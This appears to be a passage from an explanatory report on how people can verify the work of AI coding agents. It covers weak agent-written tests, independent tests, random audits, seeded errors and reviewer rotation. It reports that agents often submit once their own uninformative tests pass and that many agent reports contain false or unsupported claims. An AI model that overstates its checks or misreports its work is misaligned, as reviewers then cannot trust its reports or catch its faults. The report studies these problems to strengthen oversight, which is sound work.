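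If an agent's tests catch 14% of faulty programs, the other 86% pass. Even if every correct program also passes, the likelihood ratio of "my tests pass" is only 1/0.86, or about 1.16. A reviewer who was 80% confident in the work should become about 82% confident, nearly the same as in the second section's invented example. Tests written from the description would raise confidence only to about 84%. These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, because Konstantinou and colleagues left out the easiest faults, kept the hardest one for each task, and used mostly small or inexpensive models.

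The presence of tests is also weak evidence that an agent solved the task. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined six models' attempts at the same 500 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it failed, a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. In the test files of the five models that often wrote them, more statements printed a value than checked one. A printed value can help an agent understand a program, but printing it won't make the test fail if the value is wrong. Encouraging or discouraging test writing in four of the models made no significant difference to how many tasks they solved.

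Agents' tests do sometimes add evidence. Dipongkor and colleagues found that these tests increased the share of changed lines executed in 35.9% of the Java pull requests that included test changes and 22.5% of the Python ones. Many of the remaining Java changes already had full coverage, but most of the Python pull requests without a gain had new tests that did not execute any more of the changed lines.

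### Tests that someone else writes

A single well-chosen test can catch many errors that typical tests miss. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that need repair after an update to the software they depend on. Such a program may run without errors but produce a different result than before, such as the label "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH". The researchers assembled possible repairs from short pieces of code and ran them all. A check with typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the published notes about the update, reduced this to 6.5%, and the check still rejected only about 1% of correct repairs.

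Three inputs from a language model that had not seen the repairs worked almost as well, letting through 7.0%. In both cases, running the old program on the old software gave the correct result, so no model had to supply it. Reviewers can do the same whenever a change is supposed to preserve a program's behavior.

The benefit was less certain when models wrote whole programs. The unusual input cut the share of wrong programs that went undetected from 51.7% to 11.4% for one model, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna, which made few mistakes. A stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to catch, although there were too few to be sure.

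The tests may not need to come from a different AI. In an exploratory analysis by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, models' own tests caught wrong repairs about as well as tests from other models, and the test writer's ability seemed to matter more than its independence. The models in this analysis wrote their tests before attempting the repair, which may explain why the results seem to differ from those of Konstantinou and colleagues. Seeing the faulty code may therefore do more harm than using the same model for both the tests and the repair.

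A preregistered experiment in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) fits this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services from written specifications and tested them. The same model then wrote more tests in a fresh conversation, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The services turned out to be correct, so the researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests would catch. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% and the fresh tests 95.4%. Tests from another company's model, GPT-5.5, also caught 85.1%, possibly because that model was worse at the task.

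The builder had mostly implemented the subtle requirements correctly but not tested them. For example, one service used a key to stop a repeated payment request from going through twice, and the key had to belong to the user, not to a single login session. The builder's tests never caught a planted fault in this rule, so a later change could have broken it without failing any test.

If a single failed test had been enough to stop a release, the fresh tests would also have stopped a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Correcting a mistake in the researchers' own software reduced this to 8 of 15. A reviewer therefore needs to see which test failed and why. Sion and April did not test whether this information improves people's decisions, and they call for a study that does.

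Automatic scans can supply further independent evidence. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes how GitHub checks agents' pull requests for known security weaknesses, unsafe dependencies and leaked passwords. GitHub says similar checks on its own agent have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities, but it is unclear how many would have been caught by human reviewers. Bhati proposes matching the amount of evidence to the risk, so that a change to documentation needs much less evidence than a change to a payment system.

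### What happens after a failed check

Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the previous one, and checked the code with tests the agents could not see. Agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains.

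In another version, an agent received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair its work. Completion rose to 59%. The message gave no details about what was wrong, and agents left many of the mistakes in place. For two models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

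False alarms had little effect on completion, which fell by at most 2 points when the researchers wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten. This suggests that human reviewers often do little harm by sending doubtful work back, though it takes time and the experiment used automatic tests instead of people.

The timing of a check also matters, because requests that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those that built on working code. Mistakes that were repaired caused no lasting harm. In the second section's formula, L should therefore include the damage to later work. A check that seems too slow for one small change may be worthwhile if ten more changes will depend on it.

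### Random audits

A team that can't check every report can check a random sample. If a share p of reports contain a false or unsupported claim and an auditor always recognizes one, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 37% of reports have such a claim, as Yang and colleagues found, five audits have about a 90% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.63⁵). A team that doesn't know how reliable its agent's reports are can therefore learn something in an afternoon. If only 2% of reports have such a claim, a team needs 149 audits for a 95% chance of finding one, which takes about 25 hours at ten minutes each.

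Clean audits are easy to overinterpret. After five in a row without a problem, the true rate of affected reports could still be as high as 45%, and after 30 it could be nearly 10% (both are 95% upper limits). Auditors also miss problems. If they recognize only half of the affected reports, a true rate of 2% looks like 1%, and the number of consecutive clean audits needed to rule out a 2% rate with 95% confidence rises from 149 to 299.

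The sample has to be random because reports that look suspicious may not be typical. A team can still audit risky changes more often, as long as it chooses randomly among them and counts them separately. If the auditor also tests the work, the audits will show how often faulty work comes with a claim that it was checked. This avoids the problem, described in the second section, of counting only the faults that somebody has already found.

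### Seeded errors

Audits check the agent's reports. To test the reviewers, a team could seed errors, either by planting a fault in a finished change and leaving the sentence "all tests pass" in place, or by leaving the code alone and planting a false claim in the report. It would then record whether the reviewer noticed, and remove the error before the change reached users. The team would also have to count how much sound work reviewers reject.

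Small samples give only a rough answer. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of planted errors and z = 1.96. With these figures, it runs from about 39% to 78%. The reviewer might be missing most errors or catching more than three quarters of them. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take roughly 90 planted errors, and reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% would take about 150 before the change and 150 after. Most teams could only do this by combining the results of many reviewers.

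Airports use the same idea in baggage screening. Software inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The method suits that job because screeners make many quick decisions and the software can immediately show them what they missed. A code reviewer may see only a few changes a day, and a convincing planted fault takes much longer to prepare. Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If planting errors makes faults more common than usual, reviewers may therefore catch a larger share of the planted faults than they would of real faults at the usual rate.

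Financial auditors use a practice called reperformance, in which they repeat some of a company's own checks instead of relying on a record that the staff carried them out. A reviewer can easily do the same for a claim such as "all tests pass" by running the tests again. Repeating a check is also less useful when the original check was weak. Experience in these fields can help a team design its measurements, but it can't show how much planted errors or repeated checks would improve the review of agents' work.

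### Rotation, streaks and named owners

Yu and colleagues found that as reviewers gain experience, they approve more of agents' changes. They propose three untested measures: spreading agents' pull requests among more reviewers, having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later.

Rotating reviewers would help if experience makes them careless. But if they approve more because they have learned what an agent does well, rotation loses that knowledge. A newcomer may also know less about the project and about how often the agent's reports are wrong. Moving reviewers from one agent to another might not help either. Among reviewers who had worked with several agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for three of the four agents, though these figures come from only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

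The value of auditing streaks of approvals depends on how good the agent is. Suppose 80% of its changes deserve approval. A perfect reviewer would approve 20 in a row only about 1% of the time, so the streak would be strong evidence of careless review. If 95% deserve approval, a perfect reviewer would approve 20 in a row about 36% of the time, and someone who approves everything would be only 2.8 times as likely to produce the streak. Streaks are therefore a poor way to judge the reviewer, though they can reasonably be used to choose which approvals to inspect. Comparing approvals with later defects is more informative, because it shows whether the reviewer approved bad work.

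Naming a human owner for each change gives someone a reason to check it. In the maze experiments described earlier, people accepted fewer wrong answers when mistakes had worse consequences for them, although they may only have become more cautious. An owner also needs the time and the power to act. Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only to people who have control, and distinguishes reviews that can stop a change from advisory reviews, after which a rejected change can still go ahead. For an agent's pull request, the owner should at least be able to rerun the tests and block the merge. The owner is often the person who gave the agent the task, in which case a second person may need to check whether the request itself was right.
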